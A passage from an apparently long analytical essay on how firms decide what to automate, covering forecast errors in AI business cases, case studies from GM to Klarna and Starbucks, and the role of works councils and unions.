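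Suppose four in five of the firm's invoices are clean and the rest are messy, with handwriting or missing order numbers. The agent gets 1 percent of the clean ones and 8 percent of the messy ones wrong. A pilot on clean invoices would show an error rate of 1 percent. At €100 per error, the agent would seem to cost €2.30 per invoice, compared with €3.50 for a clerk, and to save €72,000 a year. But across all the invoices, the error rate is 2.4 percent and the agent costs €3.70 per invoice, so the firm loses €12,000 a year. The pilot could still be good evidence for a smaller project. If the agent handled only the clean invoices, it would cost about €2.55 for each, which is probably less than a clerk costs.

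Business cases can also leave out the time people spend checking the AI's work. The Work AI Institute's *Work AI Index* (2026), based on a survey of 6,000 office workers, describes a "thick, mostly invisible layer of human labor" behind workplace AI. The survey also draws on data from Glean, which sells such AI. This labour is easy to overlook because it rarely has its own budget line. If a clerk spends an hour a day correcting an AI agent's entries, for example, the accounts include that hour in the clerk's ordinary wages.

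Checking the agent's work may well be worth the money. If a clerk looks over every invoice and catches three-quarters of the agent's errors, the error rate falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, and the agent's cost per invoice falls from €3.30 to €1.80 before the clerk's time. At €30 an hour, a one-minute check adds 50 cents, for a total of €2.30. But if the check takes more than about three and a half minutes, using the agent costs more than having the clerk do the whole job, which takes six minutes. A business case that includes the lower error rate but leaves out the checking time won't show this.

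Then there is a problem of selection. A company approves the proposals with the highest estimates, and these include a disproportionate number where somebody's honest mistake happened to be on the high side. Suppose the average proposal is worth nothing, the true values vary around zero with standard deviation $\sigma_v$, and the errors in the estimates have standard deviation $\sigma_e$. If both follow a normal distribution and are unrelated, a project with an estimated value of $x$ is worth on average

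$$\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}\,x$$

If the errors in estimates are as large as the real differences between projects, a project estimated to be worth €100,000 is worth €50,000 on average. If the errors are twice as large, which is plausible for a new technology, it is worth €20,000. Companies should therefore expect approved AI projects to be worth less than estimated, even when everyone is honest.

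A company could correct for this if it knew how far off its past estimates had been. It would need post-audits to find out, but Harris and colleagues noted that most organisations have no well-developed procedure for them. In KPMG's survey, 54 percent of organisations required a cost review before approving an AI project, but a review at that stage can only compare one forecast with another. A company that can't see what its AI costs to run also lacks the cost data it would need for a post-audit.

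The benefits aren't much clearer than the costs. While 76 percent of the leaders told KPMG that AI was delivering meaningful business value, only 7 percent said their organisation had reached "established ROI" (return on investment). That gap exaggerates the problem, because respondents had to choose one of six stages, and an organisation that was still expanding its use of AI might already have been making money from it. Organisations that could fully see their costs were five times as likely to choose "established ROI", the last stage (15 percent compared with 3 percent). KPMG treats this as a reason to improve cost visibility, but companies that have used AI for longer have also had more time to set up monitoring and earn returns.

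### When the AI improves faster than the project

A large automation project can take a year or more from proposal to rollout. This delay matters little for most machines, because a robot arm bought next spring will do roughly what this year's model does, but AI agents have changed much faster.

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent tested at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

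Imagine a firm that buys 200 such projects a year from freelancers at €600 each. It could let an agent try each one first, at a cost of €20, and have an employee check the result for €60. If the work isn't good enough, the firm pays a freelancer as before. With a success rate of $p$, the firm saves

$$600p-80$$

euros per project, so the agent has to succeed more than 13.3 percent of the time. (This assumes that the employee spots every failure.)

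If the firm had run a pilot on its simplest projects in October 2025, the agent might have succeeded in 30 percent of them. The firm would then have projected savings of €20,000 a year in its business case. At the index's success rate of 2.5 percent, it would instead have lost €13,000 a year.

A more careful analyst would have used the 2.5 percent rate and recommended against the agent. But if she had applied that rate to all three years of the business case, she would have been badly wrong about the second year, when it was 41.3 percent. At that higher rate, the agent saves about €33,600 a year.

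Suppose that setting up the agent costs €20,000, and that the success rate is 2.5 percent in the first year and 41.3 percent in the next two. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the net present value is about €21,000 if the company starts immediately and about €35,000 if it waits a year. The analyst's "no" was the right decision for 2025, provided the company reconsidered in 2026. Companies that never reconsider rejected proposals would miss the saving.

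The choice of model can matter as much as the date. In the same comparison, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent. At that rate, the firm would save about €9,000 a year, roughly a quarter of what it would save with the best model.

Assuming that the rise will continue at the same speed would be just as risky. The index also covers freelance projects, and an agent's success with those is weak evidence of its error rate on one firm's invoices. A firm can learn more by keeping a few dozen of its own past jobs, including messy ones, and testing each new model on them. In the business case, it can then record the success rate at which it would change its decision, which is 13.3 percent in this example.

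Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives before most of this improvement happened. Some of those who expected no effect in the next three years may have been judging AI by what it could do in 2025.

### How to test whether forecasts guide decisions

Researchers would need a large set of business cases matched with what happened later. For each project $i$, they could compare the promised return with the actual one:

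$$\text{actual}_i=a+b\times\text{promised}_i+\varepsilon_i$$

If $a$ is about 0 and $b$ about 1, the forecasts are right on average. If $b$ is near 0, projects with high forecasts do no better than projects with low ones, so choosing by forecast is no better than choosing at random. The researchers should record volume, error rates, checking time and running costs separately, since two mistakes can cancel out and leave the overall forecast right. They would also need results for some projects that the firm rejected. A willing firm could fund a few of these at random.

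An accurate forecast may still have no influence on the decision. Researchers could measure its influence by comparing proposals just above and just below the hurdle rate, the minimum forecast return a firm requires. Suppose a firm with a 15 percent hurdle rate approves 30 percent of the proposals that just miss it and 80 percent of those that just clear it. The projects are otherwise much alike, so the forecast itself must be affecting the decision. If very few proposals fall just below 15 percent and many fall just above it, sponsors are probably adjusting their figures to fit a decision they have already made.

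The best test would resemble the experiment with the tax advisers but involve real spending. An independent engineer would estimate the error rate and checking time for every proposal, and the firm would show the decision makers the estimates for a random half of the proposals before the final vote. If seeing the estimates led them to reject more of the projects with unfavourable ones and approve more of those with favourable ones, they would be deciding by expected return, and better information would change what the firm automates. If the firm approved the same kinds of projects in both halves, either the decision makers already knew what the engineer told them, or they were deciding for reasons outside the business case. Comparing the engineer's figures with the sponsors' would show which explanation was right.

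## Automation decisions that companies later revised

Companies rarely publish their business case for automation alongside the results. Outsiders learn most about an automation decision when a company publicly revises it, because executives then have to explain what they had expected. Their explanations don't always match what they said when they made the decision.

### General Motors in the 1980s

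General Motors (GM) lost $763 million in 1980, only the second losing year in its history. Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* describes how Roger Smith, who became chief executive in 1981, visited a Toyota factory and decided that GM had to automate to compete. In 1982 the company announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, where 4,000 robots would cut GM's five-year production cycle by up to two years.

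Roger Smith blamed GM's troubles mainly on the cost of labour. He told the car workers' union that whenever it asked for another dollar in wages, "a thousand more robots start looking more practical". *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, a Tuck School of Business case study, reports that GM spent $6 billion on new technology and automation in 1983, $9 billion in 1984 and $10 billion in 1985, and puts the whole plan at $40 billion to $45 billion. Robots probably accounted for much less, since GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, described $45 billion as what the company had spent on its automotive business since 1980.

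Robert Lutz, an executive at several American carmakers, later explained that the plan had left out the cost of technicians and capital. The industry's cost accounting treated any cut in assembly labour as a saving, but an automated plant needs a great deal of capital, as well as technicians, who cost more than assembly workers. Suppose a robot line replaces ten workers who each cost $40,000 a year, but needs three technicians at $60,000 each and has capital costs of $300,000 a year. Counting only assembly labour shows a saving of $400,000, but the company actually loses $80,000. Some of GM's plants also ran at half their capacity because of computer problems, which doubled the capital cost of each unit they made.

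GM's Hamtramck plant in Detroit cost $500 million and opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 driverless carts, according to *GM's Plants*, part of a University of Texas course project. Its robots smashed cars, sprayed paint everywhere and dismembered each other. The monitoring computers produced so much data that nobody had time to read it, according to *Results*, another part of the same project.

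GM's managers knew early on that the programme wasn't working. In 1985, internal reports showed that four years of heavy spending had not reduced the Japanese carmakers' cost advantage. A year later, F. Alan Smith pointed out that capital spending seemed "almost inversely related" to operating profit. He calculated that GM could have bought Toyota and Nissan for the further $34.7 billion it was planning to spend by 1989.

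These reports were close to a post-audit, but the board kept approving Roger Smith's plans. One retired board member said, "Unanimity on this board is assumed." Company insiders held almost a quarter of the seats in 1982 and as many as 41 percent by 1986, and most of the outside directors owned fewer than 1,000 GM shares.

In 1986 GM made 11.7 cars per employee, compared with 16.1 at Ford and 57.7 at Toyota. These figures exaggerate Toyota's lead, because GM made more than two-thirds of its own parts and Toyota bought more of them from suppliers. Two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, provide better evidence. They found that productivity in GM's plants fell further from 1984 to 1991, when the new machines should have been raising it. The Tuck case study is part of a series on why smart executives fail, so it was likely to focus on Smith's mistakes. Recession, strikes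 and unpopular cars could have hurt GM whatever he had done about robots.

The University of Texas project's *Failure Reasons* contrasts Hamtramck with NUMMI, a California plant that GM owned jointly with Toyota. Toyota's managers took over an old GM factory, organised the workers into teams, and gave them more power to stop the line when they noticed a defect. They did not fill the plant with robots, and it did well. Smith supported NUMMI too, but GM spent most of the money on robots.

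### Tesla's Model 3 line in 2018

Tesla noticed in less than a year that it had automated too much, partly because its output was easy for anyone to count. The company built only 260 new Model 3 cars in the third quarter of 2017 (Fortune, 2018). *Elon Musk Admits Mistakes Caused Tesla's Model 3 Production Delays* reports that this was 84 percent below what Musk, the chief executive, had predicted (Wieczner, 2018).

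In April 2018, Musk wrote on Twitter that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake. To be precise, my mistake." He added that humans were underrated.

In a letter to shareholders a few weeks later, Tesla (2018) admitted much less. It said it had added "too much automation too quickly" in only a few places: parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moves materials through the factory, and two steps of final assembly. People had "temporarily" taken over some of this work. The company said automation had been very successful in body welding and motor production, and that it was as committed to automation as ever. Tesla needed its investors' confidence, so it had a reason to play down the reversal. But the letter also lists which steps went wrong, which makes it easier to check than a tweet.

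Tesla seems to have underestimated how much one unreliable step can hold up the rest. Suppose a line has 50 steps in a row, each works 99 percent of the time, and there are no spare parts waiting between them. If the steps fail independently, the whole line runs only

$$0.99^{50}\approx 61\%$$

of the time. Tesla had in fact cut final assembly to fewer than 50 steps, about 70 percent fewer than on a conventional line. With the 167 or so steps that this implies for a conventional line, the same reliability would give 19 percent. The simpler design was a good idea, but the battery module line still held everything up for months.

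A business case based only on the cost per car once the line is running would leave out the cost of this delay. Tesla's best week in April 2018 produced 2,270 cars, and its target was 5,000. If each car sold for $50,000, the shortfall would postpone about $137 million of sales a week. A thousand extra workers at $2,000 a week each would cost $2 million a week. Tesla had more than 450,000 reservations to fill, so it could easily justify the workers, even though it expected them to lower its profit margin for a while.

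In its shareholder letter, Tesla rejected the assumption that the best existing car factories are the best possible ones. Musk wasn't copying a rival the way Roger Smith had. He may have had too little respect for what GM and other carmakers had already learned about robots.

### Klarna's customer-service assistant

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats and equal to the work of 700 full-time agents. According to Klarna, customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries, and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit.

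Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's co-founder and chief executive, promoted the assistant heavily. Klarna had started 2023 with steep losses and was reportedly preparing to list its shares (Fortune, 2024), so it had good reason to advertise a cheap way of serving customers.

The $40 million works out at about $57,000 for each of the 700 agents. If most of the gain came from not paying agents, it depended on the assistant doing their whole job, including the difficult conversations. The satisfaction scores couldn't show whether it did, because the assistant and the human agents were probably answering different questions. Suppose human agents satisfy 90 percent of customers with simple questions and 75 percent of those with hard ones. If the assistant takes only simple questions and satisfies 75 percent of customers, its score will match that of the agents left with the hard ones, even though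 fewer customers with simple questions are satisfied than before.

The drop in repeat inquiries is better evidence that the assistant solved problems, though it may also include customers who gave up. One month is also too short to see whether customers leave.

In 2025 Klarna began to recruit human customer-service staff again. *What to consider if a company … wants you back* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg News that Klarna's reliance on a chatbot to cut costs had gone too far. His explanation suggests that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, which is easy to measure, and too little to the quality of the service. But he had also made the original claims, and it is more comfortable to admit cutting too far than to admit that the company's figures were misleading. Klarna kept the chatbot but reconsidered how much of the work it should do.

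### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer callers' simple questions, but it backed down within weeks. The 45 jobs were half of the 90 cuts the bank announced (Campbell, 2025, *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts*). A spokesman said that AI was "making it easier and faster for customers to get help" (Cyber Daily, 2025, *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash*).

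The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. But employees told their union that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*.

Both claims could be right. If the bot answered 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more, staff had 2,000 fewer calls to answer than they would have had without the bot, but 1,000 more than before. The bank needed to know how much customer calls had increased before it cut jobs.

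Even without any growth in calls, 2,000 calls a week looks far too low to account for 45 jobs. If each of the 45 employees spent 30 hours a week on calls, they worked 1,350 hours, so each call the bot took would have had to save about 40 minutes of staff time. Simple questions rarely take that long. At eight minutes per call, the bot would have replaced about nine people. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts, such as shorter calls or an existing surplus of staff.

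The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank conceded that the jobs were not redundant. It said its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. Chief executive Matt Comyn said the bank had apologised and that staff could stay or take voluntary redundancy (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025)).

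The bank's phrase "business considerations" is vague. It most likely refers to a mistaken workload forecast, because the bank also conceded that workloads had increased. The voice bot itself may have worked well.

### Starbucks and the missing syrup

In September 2025, Starbucks gave its North American coffee shops an app that counted milk and syrup. An employee held a tablet up to the shelf, and the app identified the items from camera images and laser measurements of distance. The company expected the app to be faster and more accurate than counting by hand, and to reduce shortages. In May 2026, it went back to counting by hand.

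Waylon Cunningham reported for Reuters that the app had been in testing for years before Brian Niccol became chief executive in late 2024. Niccol blamed shortages for hurting sales, and he decided to use the app nationwide. He was under pressure from investors because operating margins in North America had fallen from 18 percent to 9.9 percent in two years.

The app confused similar kinds of milk and missed some items. Employees had to wave and tilt the tablet to get it to read the shelf, which took longer than entering the numbers by hand, according to TechRadar. Starbucks' own promotional video showed the app missing a bottle of peppermint syrup.

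Years of testing should have revealed these problems, unless the tests, like many pilots, used easy conditions such as a tidy shelf and a patient employee. If counting by hand takes eight minutes and scanning takes three, the app saves five minutes. But if employees stop trusting it and recount everything by hand, the job takes 11 minutes and the company still pays for the app.

When Reuters first reported the errors in February 2026, Starbucks said the app had made products more available. In May, it said it was retiring the app to "standardize how inventory is counted" and didn't mention accuracy. But Supply Chain Dive reports that Starbucks also gave reporters screenshots of employees' comments, including one thanking the company for trusting people over "unreliable spatial recognition". The comments are more informative than the official reason, although Starbucks chose which ones to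 share.

Starbucks still wants to reduce shortages in its coffee shops. Niccol plans daily deliveries by the end of 2026, which could help whether employees or software count the milk.

### What Ford kept

Ford changed one use of AI and kept another. After its automated quality systems disappointed, it hired 350 veteran engineers over about three years, many of them former employees. (Ford put the number at roughly 300 in its press release.) Charles Poon, the vice president in charge of hardware engineering, said Ford's managers had "mistakenly" thought that feeding design requirements to an AI would be enough to produce a high-quality car, according to TTNews's *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. They had left out what experienced engineers knew but had never written down.

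The defects led to recalls. In 2025, Ford nearly doubled the previous record for recalls by a carmaker in one year, The Detroit News reports. The new engineers now run mandatory weekly design reviews and have reprogrammed the AI tools instead of scrapping them.

Meanwhile, Ford expanded a different AI system, which uses ordinary smartphones to check hoses and electrical connections on the assembly line. When it finds a fault, it alerts the operator, who fixes it before the part moves on. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that the system runs in 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras. Ford says the system checks quality very consistently, as the company wanted.

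A camera that helps an operator can be useful even if it isn't very accurate. Suppose operators overlook 2 percent of loose hoses and the camera overlooks 10 percent. If they err independently, only 0.2 percent get past both. If Ford replaced the operators' checks with the camera, 10 percent would get past. Using both means Ford has false alarms and still pays the operators' wages, so it would look worse than replacement in a business case that counted only labour.

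Ford (2026) says its factory operators contribute more than eight ideas per project on average, and that it supports those ideas with investments such as AI vision systems. People probably work harder to make a tool succeed if they asked for it, which may also explain some of the difference between Ford and Starbucks.

In June 2026, Ford ranked first among mass-market brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality, up from tenth a year before. The ranking is weak evidence that the cameras improved quality, because Ford had also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations, involved suppliers earlier and changed how it tests software. Quality also improved across the industry that year, according to J.D. Power's *Porsche Ranks Highest Overall in Initial Quality* (2026). Comparing defects in plants that got the cameras early with defects in plants that got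 them late would provide much stronger evidence.

The cosmetics company L'Oréal is a closer match for Klarna. Its customer-service advisers used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now they type a request to an AI. The time to handle a case fell by 64 percent, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). The advisers still deal with the customer, so L'Oréal can automate the tedious part without predicting which conversations will be difficult. But an adviser who spends 64 percent less time on each case can handle nearly three times as many, so L'Oréal could eventually need fewer advisers.

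### How the four accounts fit

Expected return explains much of what the companies decided in all of these cases. They wanted lower costs, more output or better quality, and most of them changed course when they didn't get it. Their estimates often used wrong or incomplete inputs. GM left out technicians and capital, Tesla underestimated delays, and Commonwealth Bank misjudged its workload. Better estimates could have changed what these companies did if somebody with authority had looked at them.

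GM doesn't fit this account well. Its executives had the disappointing figures by 1985 and kept automating anyway. GM did lose customers to competitors, and its share of the American market fell from 48 to 36 percent under Smith, but the decline took most of a decade and didn't put the company out of business.

There is much less evidence that companies automate to gain control over how people work. Smith's remark about a thousand robots is a threat to a union, but a manager might make it either to gain power over workers or only to hold down wages. The other companies have said nothing to suggest that they automated to gain control, though executives would be unlikely to say so.

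Bargaining inside the firm shows up mainly in who could get a bad decision changed.

| Company | Who noticed the problem | How long the company took to change course |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | Internal analysts and the finance chief | Still expanding after four years |
| Tesla | Anyone who counted the cars | Less than a year |
| Klarna | Unknown, but the chief executive admitted it | About a year or more |
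| Commonwealth Bank | Call-centre staff and their union | Several weeks |
| Starbucks | Coffee-shop employees and reporters | Nine months |

In at least three of the five cases, people below the top knew about the problem before the company acted. GM's analysts worked for the man whose plan they were criticising, while Commonwealth Bank's staff had a union that could take the dispute to a tribunal. That probably explains most of the difference in how quickly the two companies acted. The cost of backing out also mattered, because the bank could cancel 45 redundancies in a day, while GM could not undo its spending on a $500 million factory.

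Outside pressure is easiest to see at GM and Klarna. The business press celebrated GM's Smith as a visionary in the early 1980s, when people in the industry were asking "how many robots do you have?" After Klarna's announcement, every company wanted to know "How do we get the Klarna customer support thing?", according to *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work …*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, one of Klarna's investors. Any company that copied Klarna in 2024 was relying on one month of results, and Klarna corrected its approach too late to help that company.

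Investors can be just as poorly informed. In April 2026, analysts at the research firm Morningstar listed AI inventory tracking among the reasons Starbucks' margins should improve in the long run. Starbucks retired the tracking app a month later.

### Which reversals become public

These companies are famous, and their reversals made good stories, so these cases can't show how often automation fails. Suppose companies start 1,000 AI projects and later reverse 100. If reporters write about 30 percent of the reversals and 1 percent of the projects that work, readers will see 30 failures and nine successes. About three-quarters of the stories will be about failures, although companies reversed only one in ten projects.

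Companies also hide reversals. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a firm that makes employment tests, told Bussewitz that shareholders may love the job cuts, and that the company then has to admit "quietly" that it wasn't ready. Reported reversals therefore probably overrepresent cases such as Commonwealth Bank's, where a union had good reason to announce its victory. A company without a union could have rehired 45 people without outsiders noticing.

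Accounts of even well-known cases change as people retell them. Ziegler (2026) writes in *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* that Ford had laid off the engineers in favor of AI. Ford has said only that it relied too much on automated systems and paid too little attention to its experienced engineers. Some of the people it hired came from suppliers and had never worked for Ford. Ford's executives told reporters that the AI tools had been disappointing, but the company's press release that week credited the engineers and did not mention any trouble with AI.

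A reversal doesn't prove the original decision was foolish, either. Suppose a company gains €1 million if an AI system can do the work, and loses €300,000 on rehiring and lost customers if it can't. It should try the system if the chance of success is above 23 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, about half of such companies will have to reverse their decision, even though all of them chose sensibly. This calculation leaves out what the dismissed employees lose, because the company doesn't pay for that unless the law or a contract requires it to. It may also underestimate the cost of rehiring. Beaumont says many people don't want to return to a company that laid them off, and those who would consider it ask for more money.

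AI has also improved a great deal since some of these decisions. In late 2026, the best agents complete far more freelance projects to a professional standard than they did a year earlier, so Klarna's assistant of early 2024 is a poor guide to what a company could now automate. Klarna is expanding its use of AI. In November 2026 it opened a waiting list for an assistant that finds products and buys them for customers, according to its *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026). In Australia, the airline Qantas plans to cut 850 jobs as it uses more AI and automation, and National Australia Bank has cut 2,500, citing rapid technological change, according to Information Age's *Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI* (2026).

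Some of the mistakes have little to do with how good the AI is. Commonwealth Bank could install a much better voice bot and still cut too many jobs if it didn't check how many customers were calling. In other cases a better model might help. A current one might tell oat milk from almond milk, and might have handled more of Klarna's difficult conversations.

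## Whether workers and unions change what gets automated

Commonwealth Bank's employees got 45 jobs back, but only after the bank had chosen and installed its voice bot and announced the cuts. Unions often get involved this late. Edwards and Ramirez (2016), in *When should workers embrace or resist new technology?*, cite research on several decades of bargaining, which found that managers tended to involve workers and unions only near the end of the process. By then someone has already defined the problem and chosen the machine, so the union negotiates over pay and job grades for the workers who will run it.

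Lack of knowledge is another obstacle. In his 1988 paper on consulting unions, Thomas wrote that corporate executives and union leaders are both far removed from detailed knowledge of new equipment. If they meet to discuss a new machine, neither may know much about how it runs. In his study of four manufacturers, people below top management had often made much of the decision already.

A union representative at a plant in Wales remembered an earlier practice. Before 1995, operators, managers and unions would go together to see a new machine wherever it was already in use, and the union would then negotiate a pay rise for the extra skills. Now the union usually hears about new equipment as part of a reorganisation, according to TUC's *Poor workplace democracy can hinder innovation and health and safety*. (The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, campaigns for more consultation, and this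 is one person's memory.)

Employees can influence automation by giving informal advice, which managers are free to ignore. A union can bargain if it has something the company wants. Employee representatives on a company's board hear about the largest investments early, but boards rarely discuss a €100,000 software purchase. The law gives works councils rights that don't depend on the employer's goodwill.

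### Germany's rules, stage by stage

Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils rights of different strengths. On some matters, the employer only has to inform the council, or to consult it and consider its objections. On others, the council has a right of co-determination, which means the employer needs its agreement, or a decision from an arbitration board if the two can't agree (Business Location Center, *German Works Council Constitution Act*).

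Suppose a German firm wants an AI agent to process its invoices. The council's main rights would be:

| Stage | What the council can do | Whether it can block the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | See the plans for new working procedures, including any use of AI, and discuss their effects on employees (section 90) | No |
| Planning staff numbers | Discuss how many people the firm will need (section 92) and propose alternatives that would protect jobs (section 92a) | No |
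| Before the software goes live | Agree to or refuse software that can monitor employees (section 87) | Yes, unless the arbitration board overrules it |
| Training | Help decide how to train clerks whose skills are no longer sufficient (section 97) | The board decides if they disagree |
| Moving staff | Approve the guidelines for choosing whom to transfer or dismiss (section 95) and, in companies with more than 20 employees, each transfer (section 99) | Yes, but it can refuse a transfer only on listed grounds, and a labour court can overrule it |
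| Daily use | Demand relief if the new work puts a special burden on employees that clearly contradicts established ergonomics (section 91) | No, but the board can order relief |

Section 87 covers technical devices "designed to monitor" employees. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024), a law firm's guide, notes that a device can fall under this rule even if the employer doesn't intend to monitor anyone. Another law firm's guide, Simmons & Simmons' *Germany* (2021), says the rule applies to most software, because most software allows conclusions about how employees behave or perform. An invoice agent that records which clerk corrected which entry would probably be covered. According to Orrick, decisions a firm makes on such matters without the council are invalid.

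The council therefore has a much stronger right over whether the software can monitor the clerks than over whether it replaces them. None of the rights in the table lets the council reject the agent because it would cut ten jobs. But it may be able to use one right to bargain over something else, for example by withholding its agreement on the agent's activity records until the firm promises retraining.

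This works better when a delay would cost the firm more. If the invoice agent would save €12,000 a year, a six-month delay would cost only €6,000. A project that saves €2 million a year would lose about €1 million over the same six months, and the firm could spend a lot on retraining to avoid the delay.

The Act mentions AI in three provisions, according to the law firm Freshfields. One makes it easier for a council to bring in an outside expert when it has to assess an AI system, which helps with the lack of knowledge that Thomas described.

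The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) warns HR chiefs that employee representatives in Germany hold "a veto, not just a voice", and advises companies to involve them early. It reports higher acceptance and smoother workflows where works councils help to introduce AI. This claim is more persuasive from an employers' group than from a union, though the results may look better because companies involve councils early mainly in projects that nobody minds.

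German employers want to limit and speed up works councils' participation in certain cases, so that companies can act more freely in crises and reorganisations (dpa-AFX, *Arbeitgeber*, 2026). The metalworkers' union IG Metall rejected the idea (dpa-AFX, *IG Metall*, 2026). In December 2026, Germany's union and employers' federations reached a joint position on the opportunities of AI but not on co-determination (*DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung*, 2026). Ernesto Klengel, who directs a union-linked research institute, argues that councils are doing their best to reduce the risks of AI but will need standards that apply across companies (*Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, 2026).

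### What unions get by bargaining

In 1987, the United Auto Workers got General Motors and Ford to promise to lay workers off only if car sales fell. The companies could no longer lay workers off because of new technology, outsourcing, corporate reorganisations or productivity improvements that the union had negotiated. In return, the union accepted committees in each plant to look for ways to use more teamwork and change work practices (Katz, Kochan and Keefe, 1987).

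The promise changed which machines were worth buying, though it didn't forbid any. The robot cell from the earlier example had a net present value of about €305,000 at a discount rate of 8 percent. Suppose its whole yearly saving of €140,000 is wages, and the company has no other work for the people the robot replaces. The company then saves nothing until they retire or leave. If that takes two years, the net present value falls to about €55,000, and after three to about −€56,000, even ignoring the cell's running costs in the meantime. A company that makes such a promise should automate first where many employees are about to retire or where it needs them elsewhere. It also has more reason to look for benefits other than wages, such as fewer defects.

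A more recent British agreement gives the union a say much earlier. In 2018, Royal Mail and the Communication Workers Union set up a working group to discuss and agree on trials of new technology. The union takes part from the concept stage, according to the TUC's *Negotiating the Future of Work*. It can therefore delay a technology or ask for changes before Royal Mail has spent much on it.

But a right to take part has little effect if nobody uses it. Before a new agreement in 1989, Boeing's contract with the Machinists' union called for the two sides to introduce new technology together. Kochan and Barrett (2001), in *Case Study: International Association of Machinists Boeing Joint Programs*, found that they did little of this. There were no resources for it, and the union's leaders were wary of joint programmes with the company.

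Elsewhere, unions have accepted the technology but restricted its use. The Swedish mining company Boliden equipped its mines with a wireless network that can locate people underground, which helps in an emergency. According to Greco in *Involving Workers In Technological Change*, the union negotiated a rule that managers may not arbitrarily track where employees are or how long they spend in the restroom. Swedish law protects the right to negotiate about such changes, and union representatives sit on Boliden's board.

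Unions without such rights in competitive industries may get nothing. A British union official said that retailers roll out technology "regardless of unions' views" and that any consultation that does happen can be a shambles (TUC).

### Four changes at two Canadian factories

In 2019, the Canadian president of the Machinists' union told a union congress that the union had always had three tools for dealing with new technology: asking for a promise that nobody would lose their job, then for retraining, and, if those failed, for decent severance pay. The president thought the next wave of automation would require new ones. None of the three gives the union a direct say in which machines a company buys, though a job guarantee can change which machines are worth buying.

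Nicholson (2023), in *Implementing Automation*, quotes this speech and compares four technological changes at two factories of the same aerospace firm, one in Quebec and one in Ontario. He distinguishes managers who force a change through from those who foster cooperation, and unions that respond in a considered, timely and organised way from those that don't.

| | Organised union response | No organised response |
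|---|---|---|
| **Managers force the change** | Slow rollout, limited efficiency gains, limited new skills for workers in general | Fast rollout, managers settle for a "good enough" efficiency gain, little autonomy for workers |
| **Managers foster cooperation** | Steady rollout, clear efficiency gains, a lot of autonomy | Fast rollout, limited efficiency gains, autonomy only for workers whom managers choose |

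Both factories installed "drill and fill" robots, which makes them easy to compare. In Quebec, managers fostered cooperation at first but forced the robots through when moving them into general production. The union had no organised response at either stage. The same happened there with robots for composite parts. In Ontario, managers also forced the drilling robots through, but the union was organised. The rollout was slower and workers in general learned some new skills, but the efficiency gains were limited.

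An operations supervisor in Quebec explained how a fast rollout can waste a machine's potential. Managers set a performance target, and when the machine reaches it, they may stop helping people learn and just run production. At that point, the supervisor said, "you haven't seen yet all the problems that could occur". Managers also haven't seen what the machine could achieve if workers had more control over it.

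Only one of the four changes combined cooperative managers with an organised union, and it brought clear efficiency gains. It took place in Ontario and involved what Nicholson calls virtualisation technologies, not robots. Managers may find it easier to cooperate over a technology that threatens few jobs, and such a technology may also be easier to get working. One case can't separate these explanations. (Nicholson finished the thesis while working for an Australian manufacturing union, so he may have been more inclined to credit the union.)

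The thesis is about what happens after a technology arrives. Nicholson thinks employers dominate its design and selection, especially in countries like Canada. The Ontario union affected how fast the robots came into use and who learned to work with them, but there is no sign that it affected whether the firm bought them.

How much a union can change at this late stage depends partly on the technology. Edwards and Ramirez distinguish effects that are built into a technology from those that it only makes possible. If an effect is built in, the union can only accept or reject the technology. Computers in the 1980s, for example, could count an office worker's keystrokes per minute. Managers could leave the counter off, though researchers often assumed they would want to use the figure. A union could therefore accept the computer and still bargain over the counting.

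### Robots at three Michigan firms

Collaborative robots, or cobots, stop when they touch someone, so they can work beside people without a cage. *Boundary Crossings* (2019) describes how three car-industry firms near Detroit, all given invented names, used them. One co-author sells cobots, so the paper's success stories call for some caution.

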